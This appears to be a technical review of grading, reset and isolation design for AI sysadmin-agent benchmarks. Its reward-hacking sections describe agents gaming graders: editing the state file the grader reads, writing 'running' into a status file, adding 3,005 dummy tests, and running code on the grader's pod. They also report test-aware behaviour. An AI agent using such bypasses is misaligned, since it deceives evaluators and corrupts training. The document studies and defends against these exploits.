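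Fu and colleagues ran both tests on all 20 tasks as part of their main experiment. Every reference repair passed and every run with no action failed. Each test ran only once per task, so the results give little information about checks that occasionally fail by chance.

Passing both tests also doesn't show whether the grader correctly scores the many other ways an episode can end. In sysadmin-env, the reference repair in *eval suite* writes route settings taken directly from the text that the task's code defines as correct, so the test will pass however strict the comparison is. It would probably pass even if that text contained the wrong gateway, since the reference and the grader would share the mistake.

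A few more scripted episodes would test the grader much better. For `hpc_outage`, evaluators could try the following:

| Scripted episode | Correct result | Current result |
|---|---|---|
| The route in the other valid format, then a restart of `slurmd` | Pass | Fail |
| The correct route and no restart | Fail | Fail |
| The full repair, plus the deletion of an unrelated file | Fail | Pass, unless the command matches a destructive pattern |

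A live environment also needs an episode in which the repair disappears after a restart. People who did not design the task can also provide good test cases, since they may choose repairs its author did not consider.

### How Incident-Arena grades a repair

*Incident-Arena*, from October 2026, uses a grader designed to avoid all three errors. Thirteen of its 20 tasks use a chat application modelled on Slack, six use the business software Frappe ERP, and one uses the online shop Saleor. Twelve tasks have more than one planted fault. The agent can use only a limited set of tools, including an interface for changing particular settings.

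After the agent declares that it has finished, or runs out of time, the environment stops it and applies two tests, which Fu and colleagues call gates:

- **The outcome gate** sends new traffic to the application for 180 seconds. It measures the share of requests that succeed, the delay and the error rate. The limits come from measurements of the healthy application, which Fu and colleagues made before any agent ran.
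- **The safety gate** restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that protected data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task permits.

An episode passes only if it passes both gates. Missing or damaged evidence counts as a failure. The gates use fixed rules and no language model.

Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available reasoning level, with three attempts at each task, for 3,000 trials in total. Their summary gives the best configuration a pass rate of 64.3%, but they give 65% or 60% elsewhere in the paper. Averaged over all reasoning levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the other eight models passed between 26% and 44%. Pass rates varied even more by task, from 1.3% to 76.7%.

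The results of the two gates show how much a simple health check would have missed:

| | Passed safety gate | Failed safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed outcome gate** | 1,139 | 990 |
| **Failed outcome gate** | 246 | 625 |

Of all trials, 71% passed the outcome gate and 38% passed both gates. In almost half of the trials where the agent restored the service, it made a repair that did not last, changed something outside the task's limits, or broke another safety rule.

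Some of those safety failures may be debatable. In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. Fu and colleagues could identify the setting in 439 of these. In 261, it belonged to a different part of the system from the fault, which is good evidence of careless repair. But in 57, the agent changed the right setting and exceeded the allowed limit. The agent cannot see the grader's checks, so if nothing in the environment reveals the limit, a reasonable administrator could fail the same way.

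### Why many complete fixes still failed

For each task, Fu and colleagues listed the actions in the reference solution and looked for them in the agents' records. The agent carried out all the listed actions in 1,638 of the 2,967 episodes with usable records, but only 966 of those 1,638 episodes (59%) passed.

The reference script had passed every task with the same actions, so the remaining 672 episodes must have differed in some other way. Fu and colleagues describe two main causes:

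- **The service had not recovered.** In 340 episodes, the agent failed only the outcome gate. Sometimes it stopped while a service was still restarting or a queue was still emptying. More often, the fault had left duplicate records, inconsistent data or a backlog that the agent still had to clear.
- **The agent spoiled its repair.** In 329 episodes, it failed a safety check. In 145 of them, it moved a maintenance job to another time that was also unsafe. In 38, it corrected the size of a pool of database connections and later raised it above the permitted maximum.

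Timing may explain part of the difference from the reference script. The agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change, and some faults do more damage the longer they continue. If the script acts sooner, it has less damage to repair. A task author could check this by repeating the test with a delay before the reference script runs.

Agents that made no further changes after completing the reference actions passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that did. The delay before they declared success also mattered:

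| Time from the last correct action to the declaration | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | 71.7% |
| 2–10 minutes | 59.9% |
| 10 minutes or more | 18.6% |

This seems to contradict the finding that many agents stopped too soon. The likely explanation is that agents rarely spent the extra time just watching the service. They kept searching and making changes, often because something still looked wrong. Fu and colleagues compared attempts at the same task and found that those in which the agent quickly declared the task finished did better on 11 of 12 tasks, by an average of 20 percentage points. Differences between tasks therefore can't be the main explanation, but some attempts may already have been going worse before the agent started to wait.

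Agents also often missed part of the problem. On tasks with several faults, agents took only some of the reference actions in 595 episodes, and 15 of these episodes passed. The agent still declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595. After one fault disappears, an agent has to check whether the original symptoms are gone.

More reasoning helped only slightly. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per episode rose 2.3-fold. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 13.8, so the true effect could be zero.

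The shares in the failure analysis are approximate because it covers 1,948 failures, while the results of the two gates imply 1,861. The discrepancy is too small to change the main findings.

### What InfraBench and DBA-Bench add

*InfraBench* has a smaller set of 12 tasks, which run in containers, on virtual machines or on physical computers. The agent has root access and can log in to other machines, so it can repair or damage the system in more ways than in *Incident-Arena*. Gao and colleagues tested 18 configurations three times on each task.

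Its grader gives credit for individual checks, which Gao and colleagues sort by purpose:

| Purpose of the check | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system works again | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair survives a restart or a reload of the settings | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent cleaned up after the incident | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

The low figure for clean-up comes from just two tasks. In one, agents had to correct a Slurm cluster's settings and remove leftover software and outdated limits. They passed 44% of the clean-up checks. In the other, the Pelican task, agents had to remove a marker showing that the incident was still open, and they did so in 1 of 54 attempts.

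Many agents passed 14 of the 15 checks in the Pelican task and failed only the one for the marker. That check has a practical purpose, because an incident left open at a real computing centre can waste other people's time. But when nearly every attempt fails the same check, evaluators should also ask whether the task description makes the requirement clear.

*InfraBench* gives difficult checks more weight. If a share $p_c$ of all attempts passed check $c$, its weight is

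$$w_c = (1-p_c) + 0.1$$

A check that every agent passes has a weight of 0.1, and one that no agent passes has a weight of 1.1. The score is the total weight of the passed checks divided by the total weight of all checks. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an agent that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest one scores about 0.53, compared with 0.875 if the checks were unweighted.

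These weights keep easy checks from inflating the score, but they depend on which agents took part. If most agents misunderstand a requirement, the check for it becomes one of the most heavily weighted in the task. Gao and colleagues fixed the weights after the first campaign so that later results remain comparable.

The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code, had a mean score of 89.2% but completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. The second figure is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

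*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the repair of PostgreSQL databases under active workloads. The benchmark has 106 scenarios and restores a saved copy of the database before each run. Eight automated systems attempted every scenario once. They made a correct diagnosis in 32.7% of runs and achieved the required outcome in 19.6%. More than a third of those successful runs broke a safety requirement, so only 12.4% of all runs were both successful and safe.

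Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The human result also shows that the grader accepts the repairs skilled people choose in nearly all of the scenarios. This is better evidence for the grader than a reference script, which shows only that its author's repair can pass.

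## Keeping the graded evidence out of the agent's reach

Reward hacking here means getting a passing grade without making the intended repair. An agent might edit the record that the grader reads, switch off the program that causes the fault, or silence an alert without fixing the defect.

An agent can find a way to exploit the grader without setting out to attack it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that have a shell and other tools, and describes how they can discover a weakness, such as a metadata file or a benchmark script, through normal exploration. For example, an agent investigating a drained node has good reason to open every file that mentions the node.

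### Root access and the state file

An agent that administers a system needs root access, which lets it write to almost any file in the sandbox. When stubs replace the real services, the evidence the grader reads is also stored in files. The agent can therefore change that evidence with the same permissions it needs for the repair.

In `hpc_outage`, for example, the `systemctl` stub marks `compute-01` as idle in the state file only after checking the route file. The agent can make the same change with a text editor and skip the check, and a grader that reads only the state file can't tell which method was used. The grader's code runs outside the sandbox, so bubblewrap protects the code but not the files the grader reads.

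In this task, the shortcut lets the agent skip only the restart, because the grader also requires the correct route file, which is the main repair. The agent can skip more in `nginx_crash`. Under huggingmenfordays' scoring rules, that episode succeeds once the configuration is correct and a certain file contains the word "running". An agent that writes the word itself doesn't have to start nginx or remove the old process number that stops it from starting.

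Ordinary file permissions can't solve this. On a normal machine, a separate user could own the state file, and a service running as that user could make changes on request. The unprivileged sandbox has only one usable account, so the stubs run with the agent's permissions, and blocking the agent from writing to the state file would also block the `systemctl` stub.

### Penalties for commands that name protected files

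The project's training code subtracts 0.2 for each command that matches a list of patterns, such as one that redirects output into the state file. This takes no time at reset, but it judges a command by its spelling and not by its effect:

- **It misses other ways to make the same change.** A script or a text editor can alter the file without a redirection.
- **It punishes some harmless commands.** If the agent discards one command's error messages and then reads the state file on the same line, the text matches a pattern even though nothing has changed the file.

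The penalty may also be too small. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them, may ignore a penalty if doing so produces a higher total. In sysadmin-env's training, a complete repair earns 1 for solving the task and 0.5 for progress. One penalised edit reduces this total from 1.5 to 1.3, which is still more than the 0.15 earned by an attempt that only corrects the route. The penalty makes an honest repair score higher than a hacked one, but this helps only if the group of attempts includes an honest repair.

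Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty in such cases. A larger penalty would also make each false alarm more harmful. The penalty is part of the training code, so an evaluation that uses the server's score doesn't apply it.

### Recomputing the result and recording events outside

A grader can work out a condition from its causes instead of reading a stored answer. The simulated web portal already does this with the route file. In `nginx_crash`, the grader could check the configuration and the old process number before it counts nginx as running.

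Recomputing works for conditions that can be determined from the files the agent is supposed to edit, but it can't show whether an event happened. For example, the route file doesn't show whether the agent restarted `slurmd` after correcting the file, so some program has to record the restart.

The environment's server could keep that record in its own memory and give the sandbox a Unix socket for requests:

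1. The agent runs `systemctl restart slurmd`.
2. The stub asks the server to restart `slurmd` on `compute-01`.
3. The server reads the route file itself.
4. If the file is correct, the server marks the node as idle in its own record.
5. The stub prints the result.

An agent could bypass the stub and write to the socket directly, but it would gain nothing because the server would still check the route. The interface must accept only requests for an action. If it also accepted statements such as "the node is now idle", the agent could send false ones.

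Resets would stay fast, because the server would only have to restore a few values in memory. But discarding the file changes would no longer reset everything. If the server restored the files but kept its old record, the next agent would find a broken route and a node already marked as idle.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar defences for 20 large software projects, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. It keeps some tests and reference answers out of the sandbox until scoring. In some tasks, the grader also compares checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to check whether the agent has altered the tests or the tools that run them. Checksums suit files that should never change, so they can't protect a state file that a correct repair has to change.

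In another task, the grader rebuilds the testing program from the specification before scoring the work. This defeated the most sophisticated bypass that Desai and colleagues found, in which the agent's program recognised the visible tests and returned the expected answers.

### Probes, hidden injectors and narrow permissions

In a live environment, the grader can send requests to the repaired service from outside, so a false entry in a file doesn't help the agent. But the service can appear healthy while the defect remains. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, restarting pods in a loop clears the alert without fixing anything. SREGym's graders therefore examine the live system instead of the alerts.

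An agent with root could also replace the service with a program that returns the expected answer. A good probe tests behavior that is hard for such a program to fake, such as storing a new record and reading it back later. Probing the portal in sysadmin-env would add little, because its response depends only on the route file that the grader already reads.

SREGym hides its fault injector behind a proxy, which keeps agents from switching off the fault but doesn't protect the grader's evidence. Sysadmin-env doesn't need this protection because its faults are in the starting files and no injector runs during the episode.

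In *Incident-Arena*, the agent works from one pod and has no general credentials for the cluster. The most restricted tasks offer only specific diagnostic and repair operations. Others add limited shell access to selected pods or let the agent edit and rebuild one service. The agent can read measurements and logs but can't change them, and it can't access the private grading data. Because of these limits, the tasks cover less of an administrator's work than tasks that provide a root shell.

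Narrow permissions also depend on a well-built environment. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grader's pod. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the environment, because they had left out some of the submission criteria and the agent attacked the grader instead of completing the task. They saw reward hacking especially often in poorly built environments. This is another reason to fix the strict text comparison in `hpc_outage`, because an agent whose valid repair fails may look for another way to pass.

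Most of these defences are compatible with a fast reset:

| Defence | Main limit | Effect on a stubbed environment's reset |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for certain commands | Misses the same change in another form | None |
| Recomputed condition | Can't show that an event took place | None |
| Record outside the sandbox | Needs a safe interface | Adds a few values to restore |
| Outside probe | A stub provides little independent evidence | Small for a stub, larger if a real service has to start |
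| Hidden fault injector | Doesn't protect the grader's evidence | None, but there is usually no injector to hide |
| Narrow permissions | Restricts the work that the task can test | None |

For `hpc_outage`, it is probably best to recompute the route's condition and record the restart outside the sandbox. The agent would keep its root shell, and the reset would still take milliseconds. The team could test the change with another scripted episode that corrects the route and then edits the state file directly. The current grader would pass that episode, but the revised one should fail it.

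### How often agents try to bypass the grader

Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of agent software and model, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. A language model helped to review each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. They sorted the runs into three overlapping tiers:

- **Attempt:** a score of at least 0.3, for actions such as probing the grader or drafting a bypass.
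- **Exploit:** a score of at least 0.85, for a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.
- **Successful exploit:** an exploit that also received a passing grade.

Agents made an attempt in 13.8% of runs and submitted a bypass in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted bypasses passed. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs | Attempt | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
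| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Reward hacking may depend on the agent software as well as the model. In a separate analysis of failed runs from half of the tasks, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24% with another.

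All the attempts happened inside the sandbox, so neither a closed network nor a stronger barrier around the host would have prevented them. In one run, the agent decided that doing the task honestly was infeasible and added 3,005 dummy tests to a project that needed at least 3,000 passing tests.

The absence of successful exploits is encouraging but not conclusive. The review could find only exploits that left a trace, so it would have counted a bypass that left none as an honest pass. Before the main experiment, Desai and colleagues also asked agents to look for weaknesses in the defences, and patched 12 exploits the agents found. A benchmark without that preparation could do much worse.

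Fu and colleagues applied the same three tiers to *Incident-Arena*, which is closer to systems administration, and report attempts by all ten models. Their figures for each model come from a single judge, GPT-6 Astra, which flagged far more runs than the other three judges:

| Judge | Attempt or exploit | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
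| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.67 across the pairs of judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.20, although they ranked the runs similarly from least to most suspicious (a correlation of 0.85). They mainly disagreed about where suspicious behaviour begins.

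The figures for each model are therefore weak evidence of which models hack most. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the models under test. The comparison leaves out 728 runs, nearly all because at least one judge refused to score them. If judges refused most often when a run looked like an attack, the comparison is missing some of the worst cases.

The exploit tier in *Incident-Arena* also includes deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting repair, which is bad administration but different from tampering with a grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, is stricter and counts an attempt only if the agent carries out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. Under this rule, an agent that edits a state file believing this is the repair would probably not count, although its passing grade would still be wrong.

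Because of such differences, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining reward-hacking rates from different tests. It recommends that each report state how reviewers identified exploits, whether the agent could inspect the grader, and whether the behaviour continued after evaluators closed the loophole.

### Why training magnifies a flaw

The model doesn't change during an evaluation. If agents exploit a flaw in 1 episode in 1,000, the average score hardly changes, and evaluators can correct the affected results later. During training, however, each successful exploit makes the next one more likely.

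GRPO gives each attempt in a group an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose three of four attempts fail and earn 0, while the fourth edits the state file and earns 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the hacked attempt has an advantage of about 1.7. A genuine repair would get the same advantage. On a hard task, where genuine repairs are rare, the exploit may be the only success the model learns from.

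*Steering RL Training* demonstrates the effect with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model was supposed to solve programming problems, but it could also overwrite the function that tested its answers. It hacked or tried to hack the test 0.09% of the time before training and 79% of the time after about 80 to 100 training steps. The behaviour appeared in every run.

A test before training could easily miss a rate of 0.09%. In 100 trial episodes, the chance of seeing even one such attempt is about 9%. One of sysadmin-env's example training runs has 100 steps with groups of four. If each step uses one group, the chance of at least one attempt in the 400 episodes is

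$$1-(1-0.0009)^{400} \approx 0.30$$

Longer runs and larger groups raise that chance. Prime Intellect, an AI company, studied reward hacking by deliberately planting loopholes and found no starting rate low enough to be safe. Training amplified even behaviour that started near 0%, though more slowly.

In a test of larger models cited by *EvalSafetyGap*, DeepSeek-V3 exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This is a single pair of models, so it doesn't show how much training would change another model.

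Exploits can also use fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than honest attempts at the same task. In *SWE-Marathon*, they used 5% to 45% as many. During training, sysadmin-env gives up to 0.2 extra reward for finishing in fewer steps, so a shortcut that saves several commands would earn more than the full repair unless it triggered the penalty.

Closing the loophole after training doesn't undo what the model has learned. The team would have to remove the behaviour through further training or return to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared.

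## How realism, reset speed and isolation constrain one another

Sysadmin-env resets its files in milliseconds and needs no administrator rights, but it only imitates a cluster. *Incident-Arena* runs production applications on separate cloud machines but has to build a new cluster for every episode. Most of the trade-off between realism, reset speed and isolation comes from the cost and limits of current tools. A smaller part would remain with any tools, because it concerns time and systems outside the sandbox.

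### Realism and reset speed

Resetting files does not restore a real service's memory or open connections. Checkpoints that include running processes can restore them. DeltaBox restores such a checkpoint in under 2 milliseconds, though only for a small worker program.

*Planarian* (2026) describes an obstacle to repeated checkpoints. It saves a sandbox's processes with CRIU and its files with a snapshot. After a first full checkpoint, CRIU can normally save only the memory that has changed. After a restore, however, it saves all the memory again, because the restored process started later than the earlier checkpoint. CRIU checks these times because a new process can get the same process ID as one that has exited, and CRIU could then combine the new process's changes with the old one's memory. The obstacle is an engineering limit, since Planarian removes it by changing the recorded time of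 the earlier checkpoint so that only the restored process passes the check.

Virtual machines offer a broader solution. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that the sandbox system E2B briefly pauses a machine, saves its files and memory, and can later start several new sandboxes from the same snapshot. This would suit live incidents well because, according to Wang and colleagues, every live run has to establish a clean system, warm up the workload, activate the fault and verify it before the agent can start. Evaluators could do this once, take a snapshot and start each episode from it. If the whole cluster runs inside one virtual machine, as in *Incident-Arena*, the snapshot also captures every node at the same moment.

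If loading such a snapshot took as long per megabyte as in Readie, a cluster using 8 GB of memory would need about 25 seconds. That is slow compared with a file reset but much faster than a five-minute deployment.

A snapshot cannot undo changes the agent has made in systems outside the virtual machine. Some realistic behaviour also takes time. Evaluators can start an episode three hours into a memory leak, but to test whether a repair lasts three hours, they have to wait three hours or speed up the leak artificially.

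### Realism and isolation

Realistic administration tasks need privileges that a sandbox normally withholds. The nested machines in sysadmin-env require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, and Fu and colleagues needed privileged containers for Kubernetes.

Both problems come from sharing the host's kernel. Using whole cloud machines, as Fu and colleagues do, therefore resolves the conflict over privileges but costs more per episode.

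Realistic network access is harder to reconcile with isolation, because human administrators look up error messages, read source code and download packages. Fu and colleagues allow only some of this. Their agent runs in a pod with no direct internet connection, and all its outside requests go through a proxy. The proxy allows general internet access during set-up but restricts this to model APIs and package hosts before the agent starts. DNS resolves only names inside the cluster, and other rules block direct connections to public addresses.

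These restrictions also block the agent from GitHub, which hosts the source code of two of the applications. A human repairing the same software would probably look there. Fu and colleagues give up some realism to prevent the agent from finding published answers.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 real servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call tools. The servers return the rate limits, version mismatches and temporary errors that imitations usually leave out. They run in containers that can connect only to approved addresses, and evaluators restart them between runs. But restarting a local server would not undo a change to an account on an outside service. Some conflict is unavoidable when a task's realism depends on a system that the evaluators do not control, because the agent has to be able to reach that system and the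 evaluators may be unable to reset it.

### Reset speed and isolation

*TClone* (2026) places gVisor and two lightweight virtual machine systems, Firecracker and Kata Containers, between ordinary containers and full virtual machines in both isolation and overhead. The overhead arises at different points. A namespace sandbox starts quickly and runs programs at normal speed. gVisor adds work to system calls throughout the episode. A microVM runs programs on a real kernel but takes longer to save and restore.

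Much of that restore time has little to do with isolation. Dong and colleagues measured a restore time of 424.7 milliseconds for E2B. Waiting for the agent program's first response after the machine resumed took 61% of that time, and restarting E2B's control program took another 24%. Everything else took about 64 milliseconds.

Saving a virtual machine takes longer because its memory must be saved too. In CubeSandbox, the memory snapshot took about 705 milliseconds, or 84% of the 839.8-millisecond checkpoint. This delay matters in a tree search, which saves many intermediate states. An ordinary evaluation returns to the same starting state each time, so it only has to save that state once.

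Total start-up time also depends on how often the sandbox starts. Because sysadmin-env's HTTP server starts bubblewrap for every command, start-up could take 2.7 seconds over a 90-command episode, more than six times as long as one E2B restore. A microVM that stays open for the whole episode could therefore take less total time to start than bubblewrap, even though bubblewrap is the lighter sandbox.

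Evaluators can also combine bubblewrap with a microVM by running all of sysadmin-env inside the microVM. The environment would keep its fast file reset, and the host would have the protection of a separate kernel. Episodes inside the microVM would still share a kernel, so an agent that broke out of bubblewrap could affect other episodes. Starting a new microVM for each training run, or after every few hundred episodes, would limit the damage.

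The conflict between speed and isolation is almost entirely an engineering problem. Memory use is the more lasting constraint, because every extra kernel takes up memory and so reduces the number of sandboxes that fit on a machine.

### The main designs compared

| Design | What answers the agent | How it returns to the start | What protects the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubs in namespaces (sysadmin-env) | Scripts that use a state file, plus real shell tools | 2.4 ms for the files, about two seconds or more for the full Gymnasium reset | Kernel rules only; the network is often shared |
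| Saved answers (Wang and colleagues) | Output from a real cluster, with no repairs | Nothing to restore | The agent can only look up saved output |
| Predicted output (*SWE-World*) | Real file edits, with a language model predicting what programs print | Discards file changes | A small sandbox; project code never runs |
| Containers under gVisor | Real programs on an imitation of the Linux kernel | Discards file changes and restarts the container | A second kernel in software |
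| MicroVM restored from a snapshot | Real services on a real kernel | 0.4–0.6 s in code-repair tests, probably longer for a cluster | A separate kernel and hardware separation |
| Small live cluster (Clark and colleagues) | Real applications under Kubernetes | Up to five minutes on a laptop | Depends on the machine around the cluster |
| Cloud machine per episode (Fu and colleagues) | Production applications under load | Builds a new cluster | A virtual machine and a filtered network |
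| Outside services (*MCP-Atlas*) | Real servers and the services behind them | Restarts the servers; outside changes may remain | Containers with a list of permitted connections |

For the Slurm example, the microVM is the most promising option. It could hold a real controller, munge and two copies of `slurmd`, and restoring a snapshot would remove the need to start them for each episode.

### The argument that success on stubs carries over

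Evaluators who use stubs still want to know how an agent would do on a real system. Their reasoning usually depends on four premises:

1. The stubs answer as the real tools would.
2. The stubs cover the commands that the agent would try.
3. The grader accepts all good repairs and no bad ones.
4. The agent behaves the same way if it suspects a test.

If all four premises hold, an agent that repairs the stubbed incident should also be able to repair the real one. A score can be useful even if the premises don't hold perfectly, but each one that fails makes the score weaker evidence that the agent can repair the real incident.

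Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, treat this as a version of a familiar problem in robotics. They define the gap for an agent $\pi$ as

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is its score in simulation and $\psi_r$ is its score on the same measure in reality. They attribute the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. The premises about stubs, commands and grading cover all of these. Suspicion of a test has no category of its own in this scheme, which comes from a field where controllers do not normally reason about whether they are in a simulator.

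### Do the stubs answer as the real tools would?

Evidence from robotics suggests that simulated scores can closely match real ones. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) compares the two for 22 combinations of robot and task. The correlation is 0.97, and the simulated score is never more than 0.11 below or 0.08 above the real one. But the simulation was fitted to measurements of real robots and objects. The paper on the Slurm stubs reports no comparison with a real cluster.

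For `hpc_outage`, the premise is false at an important point, because restarting `slurmd` would not reopen a real drained node.

The method in *MCP-Persona* (2026) could find such errors systematically. It takes recorded requests to real tools, replays them on simulated tools, and compares the responses. The paper treats a simulated tool that accepts an invalid request as the most harmful case, because the agent then appears to have succeeded. A similar test for Slurm would put a small real cluster into each starting condition, record a few hundred commands, and run the same commands on the stubs.

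Stubs can also be unrealistically reliable. Liu and colleagues recommend adding timeouts, incomplete responses and other disturbances in a controlled way. For example, the `sinfo` stub could occasionally fail to reach the controller. A fixed random seed would give every attempt in a group the same failures.

Less realistic environments may also understate unsafe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more of it than less realistic ones testing similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

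### Do the stubs cover what the agent would try?

Agents can repair code almost as well without a working environment. *Dockerless* (2026) compares leading models on the same issues with each project's full environment and with a minimal Ubuntu image that lacks the project's dependencies and test runner. Their scores are only a few percentage points lower with the minimal image.

This is probably better evidence about code repair than about missing commands in general. A model can often find a bug by reading the source, but it needs a command that shows a node's state to find out which node is drained.

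Small gaps also add up over a long episode. Suppose the stubs handle 98% of an agent's commands correctly and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ commands is

$$1-0.98^n$$

The chance of at least one failure is 15% for the eight-command reference repair. Agents in *Incident-Arena* took 68 steps on average, and over 68 commands the chance would be 75%. Many of these failures would be harmless, but an agent that investigates thoroughly would encounter more of them than one that goes straight to the expected repair.

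The agent trajectories reported by Wang and colleagues suggest how an agent might react to misleading output from a stub. Some agents ignored an empty result that was an important clue, while others tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the failure as a symptom of the incident. Agents already misread correct output from a real cluster, and a stub would add to those mistakes.

### Does the grader accept exactly the good repairs?

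The exact-text comparison in `hpc_outage` can reject a good repair, but graders also accept bad ones. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of patches on SWE-bench, a set of code-repair tasks, count as correct even though they fail the developers' own test suite.

A grader for administration work also has to check whether the agent did only what it was allowed to do. In another study that Fu and colleagues cite, coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped their limits in 55.8–67.8% of runs. The grader for `hpc_outage` would miss most such actions.

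When the check happens also matters. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran matching tests in a smart-home simulator and on real devices. In one test, an agent switched off a light and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator reported success in all five held-out trials, but a camera showed that the real light was still on each time. Every trial passed when the check came after the light had settled. The paper also cites an earlier result in which waiting three seconds before grading raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44% to 62%.

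A real Slurm node has a similar delay, since it becomes available only after it registers with the controller. The stub changes the node's status before the restart command finishes, so an agent trained on it never learns to wait for the node to register.

The best evidence for this premise comes from live benchmarks with thoroughly tested graders, such as *DBA-Bench*, whose grader accepted human administrators' repairs in nearly all scenarios. No comparable test exists for sysadmin-env.

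### Does the agent behave the same way if it suspects a test?

Models can often recognise a test when asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen one from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

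*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the score was the share of answers indicating that it did. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set could underestimate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

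The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Today's leading models are newer still and can probably recognise tests at least as well.

The exact scores are best read cautiously, because the real conversations came from public collections that may differ from normal use, and the model that generated a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they would consider the question without being asked.

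Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots and checks their visible reasoning for such suspicion. In hazardous tasks, it appeared in 19% of episodes where the model gave a single response and 6% of those where it had continuing control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion had no consistent effect on outcomes, and in one episode a model decided that the test probably required it to carry out a dangerous instruction, and did so.

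This correlation could arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks also look most like tests. Li and colleagues summarise experiments that provide stronger evidence. When researchers changed the internal signals associated with test awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed too.

*SayDo* found no such suspicion in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence that the model did not notice the test, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

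An agent that realizes it is in a repair test might take more care, deliberately do badly, or take risks because it thinks nothing real will break. It might also look for the answer in the test itself. In `hpc_outage`, the agent's shell must be able to read the `systemctl` stub to run it, and the stub compares the route file with the correct text. An agent that opens the stub can probably find either the correct text or where it is stored.

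Sysadmin-env also has many cues that would reveal it as a test. Its basic sandbox is named "sandbox", system commands are short scripts, and a 100-byte file fills a disk. Fu and colleagues tried to avoid such cues in *Incident-Arena* by removing Markdown formatting and anything that resembled AI-written text from their instructions. They still had to include a time limit and directions for submitting, which a real incident would not normally have.

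Evaluators can test the premise by running the same incident with and without obvious cues. Changing the hostname to something like `login01` would be an easy start. They could also measure how recognisable each version is as a test by using *EvalDetectBench*, which works with any evaluation built for Inspect.

### A study of the same incidents on stubs and on live systems

No published study appears to have run the same operations incidents on both stubs and a live system. Sysadmin-env provides no evidence of transfer from stubs to live systems either, because it has no documented results from a trained model. In their main documentation, huggingmenfordays report only one model run, which tested GPT-5.4 nano on the three simple tasks.

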